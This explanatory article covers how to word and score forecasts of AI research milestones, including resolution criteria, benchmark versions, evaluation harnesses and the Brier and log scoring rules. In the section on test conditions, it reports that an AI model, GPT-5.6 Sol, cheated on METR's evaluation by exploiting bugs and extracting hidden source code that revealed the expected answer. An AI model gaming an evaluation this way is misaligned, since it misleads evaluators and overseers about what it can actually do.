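# Scoring forecasts of AI research milestones: predictions tied to events and predictions tied to dates

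## What a forecast of an AI research milestone consists of

A forecast of an AI research milestone is a statement, made in advance and usually with a probability attached, about what AI research will produce. It may concern the contents of a laboratory's next paper, a system's result on a named test, or the best score on a benchmark at the end of a year. Forecasts of this general sort go back decades. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, counted 19 surveys on when human-level or general machine intelligence would arrive, the first from 1972. Many forecasts of smaller results can be checked within months or a few years. Some forecasters word their forecasts to be checked when an event happens, and others to be checked on a calendar date. This choice can reverse the verdict on what looks like a single claim.

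In an invented example, two forecasters make predictions about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. One writes, "The next interpretability paper from lab L will beat a standard baseline," where a baseline is the established method that researchers compare a new one with. The other gives the claim a deadline and writes, "By 31 December some paper will have done so."

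Suppose L publishes nothing more this year. Its next paper appears in February with a method that beats the baseline, which no other group has done by then. The claim about L's next paper is true, but the claim with the deadline is false because the result came a few weeks late.

Now suppose L publishes in September and its method loses to the baseline, but in November a university group publishes a method that beats the baseline. The claim about L's next paper is then false, and the claim with the deadline is true.

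The two wordings differ in whose paper counts and in timing, but the difference in timing is enough to give them different verdicts. Suppose the deadline version also covers only lab L, and L publishes a losing paper in September and a winning one in November. The two claims still get different verdicts, because the September paper has already settled the claim about L's next paper. If L instead closes its interpretability team and never publishes on the subject again, nobody can ever judge the claim about its next paper, but the deadline claim still has an answer at the end of December.

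### Milestone, probability, resolution

A milestone is the research result, release or measured level of performance that a forecast is about. In the example, it is the win over the baseline. The word comes from surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed 352 people who had published at two machine learning conferences. They estimated when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and random subsets of them estimated when 32 "milestones" would become feasible, each a task at which AI would equal or surpass human professionals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) kept both the word and the idea of feasibility. Feasibility is hard to check because a laboratory may be able to achieve a task but never try it, and outsiders would not know. A forecast meant to be scored needs a milestone that leaves public evidence, such as a paper, a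 released model or an entry on a leaderboard.

A probability forecast gives the milestone a numerical probability, as in "L's next paper will beat the baseline, 30%." If the paper does beat the baseline, that counts slightly against the 30% forecast and much more against a rival's 5%. It doesn't refute the 30% forecast, which allowed for that result three times in ten. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts, contrasts eclipses, which people can predict almost with certainty, with coin flips, where people can state the odds but not predict the result. Most research results lie somewhere between the two, and a forecaster who may only say "yes" or "no" cannot express where.

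Resolution is the decision, after the fact, on what the outcome was. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can resolve a question, and they can resolve a yes-or-no question in four ways: Yes, No, Ambiguous (the facts are too unclear to tell) or Annulled (the facts are clear, but an assumption behind the question turned out false). Metaculus doesn't score ambiguous or annulled questions. A prediction is void if it goes unscored because its condition failed or its measure no longer exists. A sensible judge would void the claim about L's next paper once it was clear that no such paper was coming.

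Here, "resolution" always means the decision about a forecast's outcome. In the statistics of forecasting, the word also means how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. It has that second meaning in the prompt printed in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025).

Resolution criteria are the written rules for making that decision. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* call them the "backbone" of a question, and elsewhere Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, because forecasters who take part accept how the site will judge them. If two people read the criteria carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own, and any average of their forecasts will mix answers to two different questions. The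 invented claims above would have this problem, because neither forecaster has said which baseline is the standard one or whether a long post on the lab's website counts as a paper.

### Three shapes of answer

Most forecasting questions ask whether X will happen by a certain date, when X will occur, or what the value of X will be by a certain date. Metaculus gives these three forms as templates, and each calls for a different kind of answer.

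| Shape of answer | Invented example | What the forecaster states |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Will L's next interpretability paper beat the baseline? | One probability |
| A date | When will a paper first beat the baseline? | Probabilities spread over the calendar |
| A level on a measure | What will the best published score on the test be on 31 December? | Probabilities spread over possible scores |

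For questions about dates and levels, Metaculus forecasters draw a curve over the range of possible answers, and their score improves with the curve's height at the correct answer. A question about when the World Health Organization would next declare an international health emergency resolved as 23 July 2022, the day of the declaration. Such questions can also resolve without a specific date. The range for a question about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster ended on 29 March 2022, before the booster had flown, so Metaculus resolved it as later than that date.

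Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out that anyone can cut a range of dates or numbers into intervals and treat each as a yes-or-no question. Turning a yes-or-no forecast into a forecast over a range is harder, because a single probability for a single deadline contains so little information. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a forecaster gives a high probability that something will happen by 7 July, and it happens on 14 July. The forecast scores poorly, although most people would call it close, especially if it was made a year ahead. A forecaster who had spread probability over the whole calendar would have put some on 14 July too.

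The form of a question can change the forecast people give. Zhang and colleagues asked some researchers how likely human-level machine intelligence was within 10, 20 or 50 years, and asked others in how many years they expected it with 10%, 50% or 90% probability. Both versions elicit points on the same curve of probability over time, so a respondent with a settled view would give matching answers to either. The respondents who were given probabilities gave timelines 57% shorter than those who were given years. The question concerned a remote and loosely defined outcome, so the gap may well be smaller for next year's benchmark scores, but it is a reason to be careful about directly comparing forecasts of when a milestone will occur with forecasts of whether it will occur by a given date.

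### Event-based and date-based predictions

People judge an event-based prediction when a named event occurs, such as the release of a lab's next paper. They judge a date-based prediction on a fixed calendar date, regardless of what has come out by then.

In an event-based prediction, the event and the milestone are usually separate. The release of L's paper determines when somebody checks the prediction, and the comparison with the baseline is what they check. In a date-based prediction, the deadline determines when somebody checks, although a "yes" may be known earlier. In an example that Lee and colleagues use, the question on 12 December 2023 was whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft and return it from orbit by June 2024, and the answer was known on 14 March. A "no" can't be confirmed until the deadline. The deadline also gets closer, as RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Introducing Rolling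 Question Formats* notes of questions with a set date, so someone who forecasts in November has a shorter period to consider than someone who answered the same question in March.

Yes-or-no questions and questions about levels can be event-based or date-based. "What will L's next model score on the test when L releases it?" is event-based, and "What will the best score be on 31 December?" is date-based. A "when" question combines the two, because people judge it when the milestone arrives or, if the range has an end date, on that date.

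A real pair of wordings closely matches the invented case. Before Anthropic, an AI company, published a paper on sparse autoencoders (a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret), the researcher Stephen Casper made event-based predictions about it, listing ten things it might contain and giving each a probability, from 99% down to 5%. The Manifold market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* later used the same ten items, but it set a deadline of 26 May 2025 and did not require Anthropic to do the work. Public evidence from anyone would count, provided the model was roughly as good as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The market also combined the ten items into one question about whether at least eight would happen, so its price is not comparable with any of Casper's ten probabilities.

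"Event-based" and "date-based" are working labels for what triggers the judgement, regardless of whether the subject of the forecast is an event. "Event forecasting" has a much wider meaning in the research literature. Zhao (2020), in *Event Prediction in the Big Data Era*, defines an event as any real-world occurrence with a time, a place and a topic, and gives earthquakes, civil unrest, system failures and crimes as examples. *A Survey on Event Prediction Methods from a Systems Perspective* (2023) uses the phrase "future real-world occurrences". In work on language models, Lee and colleagues define the task as predicting whether specific events will happen, and their standard example of a question includes a deadline. By that usage, nearly every date-based prediction counts as event forecasting.

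Forecasting platforms recognise this difference, though not under these names. Metaculus gives question writers separate advice for each case on when to stop taking forecasts. If the outcome will come at an unknown time and probably does not depend on that time, as with the success of a rocket launch, the question should close retroactively, shortly before the launch. If the outcome depends on something that may never happen, the writer picks a period of interest and the question stays open until near its end. Outsiders rarely know when a research paper will appear, as with the rocket launch, but it is less safe to assume that a paper's timing and outcome are unrelated. A lab can hold back a weak result and keep working on it, in which case a late paper is more likely to report a success.

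The same guidelines cover events whose date is known in advance, such as a scheduled contest or a regular release of data, and for these the two kinds of prediction are nearly the same. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition for school students, so "an AI will reach gold standard at the next Olympiad" and "an AI will reach gold standard at an Olympiad by the end of the year" usually have the same answer. The answers can differ only if the schedule is disrupted, as when the contest is postponed or a result comes to light months after the medals are awarded. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which grew out of a bet between two researchers, combines the two kinds of prediction by naming both the contest and a final year.

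### Who makes these forecasts, and why anyone scores them

Some forecasters are individual researchers who, like Casper, write down what they expect from a colleague's or a rival's next paper. Others answer as members of a panel. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs one that includes more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 "superforecasters", people who were highly accurate in earlier tournaments on geopolitics. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes this panel. Platforms such as Metaculus pool forecasts from anyone who signs up. Metaculus reports a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, whereas Good Judgment Open's trend line shows the mean of the most recent 40% of current forecasts, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

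Prediction markets get their probabilities from prices. Traders buy when they think an outcome is more likely than the price implies and sell when they think it is less likely. They use real money on Polymarket and play money on Manifold. Lee and colleagues count Metaculus as a prediction market, but Metaculus says it is not one, because its users state probabilities directly instead of trading.

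Scenario authors instead write a connected story of how AI might develop, with dated steps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *AI 2027*, which traces a path from current systems to AI that automates AI research. To score a scenario, a reader first has to extract separate claims from the story, and may also have to supply the resolution criteria.

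Scores show forecasters whether the things they called 80% likely have happened about 80% of the time, an agreement known as calibration. A well-chosen scoring formula, such as the one Metaculus uses, also gives forecasters no reason to state a probability other than the one they believe. A series of scores helps other people decide whose forecasts deserve attention, but few such series exist for AI. In a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people checked, Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of forecasting about artificial general intelligence. They add that experts, however well they know the systems, have no track record of forecasting artificial general intelligence.

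Milestones that resolve soon can fill part of the gap, though how much they reveal about the long run is disputed. Sarma and colleagues doubt that skill on short questions carries over to unprecedented changes. They cite a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed widely about AI risk after months of structured discussion. This is weak evidence for their doubt, because the disagreement shows that at least one group is wrong but not which one, or whether that group includes the better short-term forecasters. Disagreement is just as wide on some questions with checkable answers. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues report, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. A reader can't tell from credentials which quarter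 to believe, but the same experts' records on earlier milestones might help.

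## Wording a prediction about a research output so that it can be judged

A forecaster can build a track record only on milestones that someone can judge, and that depends on wording chosen before the result is known. For a research output, the writer must specify whose output counts, what counts as a release, which version of which measure applies, what the threshold is, and how the test is run. The writer must also specify who has to report the result, who judges it, and what happens if the source disappears.

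A survey by AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, had unusually careful criteria, yet about half of its eleven questions had some problem. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the questions and some rulings made partway through the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later published the outcomes with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

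### Whose output, and what counts as released

One survey question was about the combined annualised revenue that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would publicly report. xAI then acquired the social network X, which added revenue unrelated to its AI products. Binksmith and colleagues said they would estimate xAI's AI revenue, although the question was about reported figures. Respondents would have known how their forecasts would be judged if the question had included the sentence "If one of these companies merges with another business, only revenue from AI products counts, and the survey's authors may estimate it."

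A prediction about laboratory L's papers needs a rule for papers written jointly with another laboratory. "A paper counts as L's if its first or last author lists L as an affiliation" is somewhat arbitrary, but anyone can apply it.

Release often happens in stages. In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra to some organisations first, with paying ChatGPT subscribers and developers due to get access over the next few days. A question about whether OpenAI would release GPT-6 by the end of that first day would resolve yes if a restricted preview counted, and no if ordinary customers had to be able to use the model. To require general access, the question writer could specify: "A model counts as released on the first day when any adult in the United States can use it, free or for payment, without applying for access." For open weights, the test is whether anyone can download the model's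 trained parameters. The date of internal use is the hardest to establish, because outsiders may learn of it months later or never.

For a paper, the stages are usually a post on the lab's website, a preprint (a manuscript made public before peer review) and a journal or conference version. If the criteria require peer review, a result that many researchers have already read can miss a deadline by months. The invented claim about lab L's next interpretability paper would be safer if it specified "the first public version, including a preprint or a post on L's website that reports its methods and results in full".

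### The measure, its version and the threshold

RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning tasks. On each, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. The survey question was about the best average on "the original 7 RE-Bench tasks", but the outcome Epoch AI reported, 1.13, came from evaluating Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them.

A yes-or-no version would be "Will the best average over the seven tasks exceed 1?" The published result can't settle that question because it covers only five of the tasks. Gemini averaged 1.13 on those five, for a total of 5.65, so its average over all seven would have been 0.81 if it had made no progress on the other two and 1.09 if it had matched the expert on both. The writer could have avoided this by adding, "An average over at least five of the seven tasks also counts." "Best score achieved" should also have been "best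 score published", since Epoch AI thought it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have done better if anyone had evaluated them.

Corrections to a published score can also change how a question resolves. Epoch AI first gave 66.3% as the best score at the end of 2025 on OSWorld, a test of whether AI can carry out everyday computer tasks, then changed it to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. Human testers had completed 72.4% of the tasks, according to Binksmith and colleagues. The question "Will an AI beat the human score on OSWorld by the end of 2025?" would therefore have resolved No on the original figure and Yes on the revised one. A cut-off for corrections prevents such a reversal, with wording such as "The judge will use the figure shown on 31 January 2026, and later changes do not count."

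The comparison with humans is also unreliable because OSWorld's maintainers update it continuously. An update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks, and about a tenth of them rely on live data from the web. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the survey avoided this problem by specifying the 40 tasks in the original August 2024 publication, though this works only as long as somebody keeps running that version.

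A benchmark may also contain mistakes that its makers find later. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In a notice of 11 May 2026 on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI warned that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it released a new version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, having corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43, 12 of them corrected.

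The answer to "Will GPT-5.5 score above 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4?" depends on the version of the benchmark. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports a score of about 35% on the old set. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports about 75% on the new one. A score of 35% is about 17 of the 48 problems in the old set that Epoch kept private. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 faulty problems and then solved all 12 that Epoch corrected, it would have reached 29 out of 41, or 71%. The corrections might therefore not explain the whole gap, and chance or different test settings could account for the rest.

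Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* had a rule that if the benchmark changed significantly, the market would use the version most comparable to the one that existed when it opened. In this case, that could well mean the old set, including its wrong answers. A forecaster interested in mathematical ability would do better to specify "the latest corrected version that Epoch AI has published by the deadline", although the forecast would then be partly about how many errors Epoch will find.

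Rounding can determine whether a score meets a threshold. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4. One wrong answer gives 97.7% on the full set of 43 problems and 97.6% on the 41 private ones, so a single run can't produce a score between 98% and 100%. "At least 98%" would probably resolve Yes on the announced figure and No on the unrounded one. "No more than one problem wrong" avoids this problem. If the possible answers are ranges, the writer has to say which range a boundary value belongs to. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* assigned it to the higher one.

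### The test conditions

Two people can use the same model, benchmark and version and still get very different scores. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. A model plays them through a harness, the software that passes it the state of the game, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported both results on the same day.

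Astra's result resolves the question "Will any model score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026?" as Yes if scores from ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness count, but leaves it open if only scores from the Standard harness count. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it keeps. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that the developer built for the model.

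The choice of harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none, well above its best Standard result at maximum effort. Naming the official leaderboard as the source would not settle which result counts, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* has results from both harnesses. The criteria need to specify the harness, with something like "at least 90% on the Semi-Private games with the Standard harness, at any reasoning effort".

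There is a reasonable case for either harness. ARC Prize uses the Standard one to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) argues for the settings OpenAI uses in its own products. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of long games. Sol scored 38.3% when its reasoning was retained and long histories were condensed. A forecaster interested in what customers can do with a model might prefer OpenAI's settings. Someone writing the question before the Provider Adapter was available could hardly have named it, but could have added, "If the organisers introduce another set-up, only the one in use when this question opened counts."

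The treatment of cheating can matter just as much. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

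| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Is the estimate over 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

"Will METR measure a time horizon of more than 24 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol?" can't be answered until someone chooses which of METR's three figures to use. METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so a judge who thought the question required one would void it. A writer could prevent both disputes by specifying "METR's central estimate, with cheating attempts counted as failures, whether or not METR considers it robust". The result could still depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks,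 which METR believes can affect how often a model cheats.

A prediction about a benchmark score also needs a rule for how many attempts are allowed. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Binksmith and colleagues excluded a 71.7% score for OpenAI's o3 because it came from the best of five attempts. They accepted only single attempts, reasoning that human engineers generally can't check their work against the hidden tests. Epoch AI nevertheless listed 71.7% as the state of the art after o3's announcement. This difference didn't affect the outcome, because the best score had risen to 80.9% by the end of the year.

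Some conditions are sensible but hard to check. The survey excluded any system whose computing cost more than paying a person to do the same task. It marked o3's 24% on FrontierMath as unconfirmed because it had no figure for what the run cost. Evaluators also change their own settings. In November 2025, less than two months before the survey's deadline, Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text they read and write) per problem, a change recorded in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Wording such as "under Epoch AI's default settings at the time of the run" would at least make clear to forecasters that such changes are part of what they are predicting.

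### Who reports the result

OpenAI reported a score of about 24% for o3 on FrontierMath, but the best score Epoch AI recorded for the same model was about 18.7%. The question "Will o3 reach 20%?" would resolve Yes on OpenAI's figure and No on Epoch's. The survey showed respondents OpenAI's figure as the starting point but used Epoch's runs for the final answer.

Traders on Manifold had the same argument about a 32% score OpenAI announced for a smaller model, o3-mini. One thought comparing the score with others was meaningless because OpenAI had used its own set-up. Another pointed out that the market's named source was AI Digest, not Epoch, and that an earlier version of the market had already resolved based on OpenAI's figure. AI Digest had not yet said whether it would accept company results. The wording "a score that Epoch AI has measured and published itself" would have ended the argument,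 but it excludes any model that Epoch doesn't test in time.

Press reports are a poor substitute for a named evaluator. After GPT-6 Astra's launch, many outlets compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that the outlet's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. If a prediction's wording had accepted "credible media reports" as evidence, that coverage would have been enough to resolve it as Yes.

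An independent evaluator may need the company's permission to publish. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says it didn't change its conclusions because of the review. Still, a forecast that METR will publish a particular result is partly a forecast that the company will allow it. A writer who doesn't want to predict that can add, "If METR publishes no figure by the deadline, the question is void."

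### When the source disappears

OpenAI used to rate its models' risks in several categories, including persuasion, from Low to Critical. The survey asked whether OpenAI would report a persuasion rating of High or above by the end of 2025. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the ratings in April 2025, and the question ended without an answer.

This question would have been better with a rule stated in advance: "If OpenAI stops rating persuasion before any model reaches High, the question is void." Using the last published rating, which was Medium, would have made the answer No. That would have rewarded people who had doubted that models would become more persuasive, even though only OpenAI's policy had changed. A question specifically about OpenAI's published ratings could reasonably use the last one.

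### A definition in several parts

Some milestones have no single measure, so writers combine several. Metaculus's question about the first "weakly general AI", for example, requires a single system to meet four criteria. It must pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges tried to tell chatbots from people. It must score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret. It must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten such exams. It must also learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

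The system also has to be unified. For instance, it should be able to explain its answer to an exam question or describe what it is doing in the game. This stops a developer from bundling four specialised programs and calling the result general. Combining these requirements makes the question hard to satisfy with a trick that works on only one test.

The answer can also depend on the criterion that interests people least. Laboratories have little commercial reason to test a new language model on Montezuma's Revenge with a limit on playing time, so a system could have the necessary ability long before anyone demonstrates it. Few developers publish enough about their training data for outsiders to count the SAT exams in it. The Loebner Prize has not run since 2019, so a judge has to decide what sort of test a system would have had to pass to win it. The criteria partly allow for these gaps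 by accepting a credible statement from the developers and by referring disputes to a vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

A forecast for the whole definition is also hard to interpret because it depends on how the results of the four tests are related. Suppose a forecaster gives each test an 80% chance of being met by some date. If the results are independent, the chance that all four are met is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the tests are always either all met or all missed, it is 80%. Separate forecasts for each part would show which one lowers the total most, and people could score the easier parts sooner.

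### Strict wording or a named judge

Even detailed criteria can't cover everything. Another of the survey's questions was whether OpenAI would report a High rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI's revised framework replaced that category with one for biological and chemical capabilities, and in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues announced that the question would resolve as ambiguous. In a later analysis, Epoch AI listed it as Yes, commenting that GPT-5.2 seems able to give non-experts meaningful help.

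Both rulings are defensible. The question literally asked about a rating that no longer existed, but it was meant to ask about a danger that OpenAI still measured under a slightly different heading. The respondents' median forecast was 30%, so a Yes counts against them, whereas a ruling of ambiguous does not.

The case for strict wording is that forecasters know in advance what they are predicting. Two judges who disagree about AI should still reach the same verdict, and neither can adjust it to fit an opinion they have already expressed in public. If the judge has wide discretion, a forecaster has to predict the judge as well as the research. The May ruling also shows that a decision announced early can still be reversed.

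The argument for judging a prediction by its intent is that research changes in ways no writer foresees. Taken literally, the survey's RE-Bench question excluded Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13, which covered only five of the seven tasks. Yet respondents could learn far more about progress in 2025 from that score than from the 0.61 on all seven tasks that Binksmith and colleagues listed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the end of 2024. Manifold's question about the top FrontierMath score excluded anything that AI experts would consider cheating or against the spirit of the benchmark. That clause can cover tricks nobody has thought of yet, which a list of forbidden methods can't. But experts may disagree about a borderline case, so someone has to make the final decision. The creator of another Manifold market, unsure which evaluations to count, planned to let someone uninvolved decide which model was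 truly the best.

Predictions about most research milestones work better with strict rules for whatever the writer can foresee and a named judge for the rest. The judge should have made no forecast on the question and should publish their reasons. Written limits on the judge's powers also help, such as "If the benchmark or rating changes, the judge may use its closest successor, but may not change the threshold or the deadline."

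### Rewriting a vague prediction

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." It described such systems as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, but there is no agreed test for that. Redwood Research tried to make the prediction checkable in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which contains most of what is needed to reword it.

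The first change is to replace the comparison with Nobel Prize winners. Redwood's author inferred that powerful AI could automate AI research and development, most remote scientific research, and most office work that people can do remotely. The author would consider the prediction clearly false if AI systems obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027, but it is unclear what to conclude if they can do one and not the others. AI research is the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies, so the claim could be narrowed to "AI systems will be able to carry out AI research and development."

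That still doesn't specify how well, whose systems count or by when. A more precise version is "By 30 June 2027, at least one company's AI systems will be able to advance AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as human researchers would." Redwood Research notes that a verdict based on public evidence could come late if companies don't release their strongest systems. The writer should therefore say that internal systems count, and allow time after the deadline for evidence to emerge.

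No benchmark measures this ability directly, so the prediction needs judges. It also needs a probability. Redwood Research's author found that some of Anthropic's statements sounded like more than 50% and others more like a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%, and settled on about 50% as an interpretation. With those gaps filled, the prediction could be:

> By 30 June 2027, at least one company will have AI systems that can advance AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least as fast as human researchers would. Systems used only inside the company also count. Three people named in advance, none of whom works for an AI company or has forecast this question, will decide by majority vote whether this happened, no later than 31 December 2027. They may use public documents and signed statements from company staff. If a majority finds the evidence insufficient either way,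 the prediction is void. Probability: 50%.

The judges still have to decide what "virtually no human help" means, and the rewrite covers only part of what Anthropic described. But the rewrite gives people who disagree a specific claim to assign probabilities to. In late 2025, Redwood's author gave the broader prediction a probability of about 6%.

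## Scoring a yes-or-no prediction

Suppose two people forecast the reworded Anthropic prediction, one at 50% and the other at 6%. If the judges decide that no company had such systems in time, the second forecaster was closer. A scoring rule measures how much closer, using a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. For yes-or-no questions, forecasters mostly use the Brier score and the log score.

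### The two formulas

The older of the two comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for forecasts such as "30% chance of rain". For a yes-or-no prediction it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability of Yes, and o is 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 if it is No. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Brier's own version added the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave exactly twice the modern figure. Other writers put a minus sign in front so that higher is better. It is worth checking which version a source uses before comparing its scores with anyone else's.

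The log score uses only the probability given to what happened:

log score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

A forecaster who gave the outcome 100% scores 0, and every other score is negative.

| Stated probability of Yes | Brier if Yes | Brier if No | Log if Yes | Log if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.01 |
| 5% | 0.903 | 0.0025 | −3.00 | −0.05 |
| 30% | 0.490 | 0.090 | −1.20 | −0.36 |
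| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.040 | 0.640 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The forecaster who said 6% would get a Brier score of 0.004 for a No and 0.88 for a Yes. A forecaster's overall score is usually the average over all their resolved predictions, leaving out void ones.

### Why the formula has to reward honesty

It might seem simpler to pay forecasters the probability they gave to the true outcome, so that someone who said 70% gets 70 cents for a Yes and 30 cents for a No. But suppose a forecaster really believes there is a 70% chance that lab L's next paper will beat the baseline. If she states a probability q, she expects to receive

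0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

dollars. This rises with q all the way to 100%. She expects 58 cents if she honestly says 70%, and 70 cents if she claims to be certain. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* makes the same point with a die. A person who knows that a six has a one-in-six chance averages 0.72 under this rule by saying so, and 0.80 by saying 5%.

Brier had seen forecasters "playing the system" in this way and wanted a score that gave them no reason to. Statisticians now call such a score "proper". *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well.

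The proof for the Brier score takes only a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of Yes is p but states q. She expects to score (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right depends only on what she believes, so she can't change it by misreporting. The second is zero if she states q = p and positive otherwise. Since lower scores are better, stating her true belief is better than stating anything else. If she believes the probability is 70%, her expected score is 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

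The log score is strictly proper too. The expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = p. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that a proper score stays proper if you multiply it by a positive constant or add a constant to it.

Even with a proper score, players may have reason to report probabilities they don't believe if the prize isn't proportional to the score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes football prediction tournaments at the University of York in which players gave probabilities for each match. If only first place wins a prize, a player in second or third place near the end does better to claim near-certainty. MacKay, who was leading the first tournament with a few games left, submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to protect his position. A bonus for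 beating a threshold score causes a similar problem. For tournaments, MacKay proposes collecting all the forecasts in advance.

### Unlikely milestones

Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone 1%, another gives it 5%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.90, both close to the worst possible, while their log scores are −4.61 and −3.00. The log scores differ by 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5, because the second forecaster gave the milestone five times the probability. If the milestone doesn't happen, the forecaster who said 1% does slightly better under either rule.

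These gaps are hard to compare directly because the rules use different scales, so it is better to compare each gap with an ordinary mistake under the same rule. If the true chance is 5%, saying 1% adds an expected 0.0016 to the Brier score. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.01, about six times as much. Under the log score, the first mistake is the larger one, adding an expected 0.041 compared with 0.020 for the second. So a forecaster with limited time should work on the toss-ups if scored by the Brier rule, and take more care over the long shots if scored by the log rule.

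On a single yes-or-no question, both rules favor whoever gave the outcome more probability, so they rank forecasters identically. Over several questions they can disagree. For example, suppose forecaster A gives each of twenty milestones a 1% chance, forecaster B gives each 10%, and one milestone happens. A has the better average Brier score (0.049 against 0.050), but B has the better average log score (−0.215 against −0.240). Compared with the observed frequency of 5%, A was closer in percentage points (four too low, against five too high for B), but B was closer as a ratio (too high by a factor of two, against too low by a factor of five for A).

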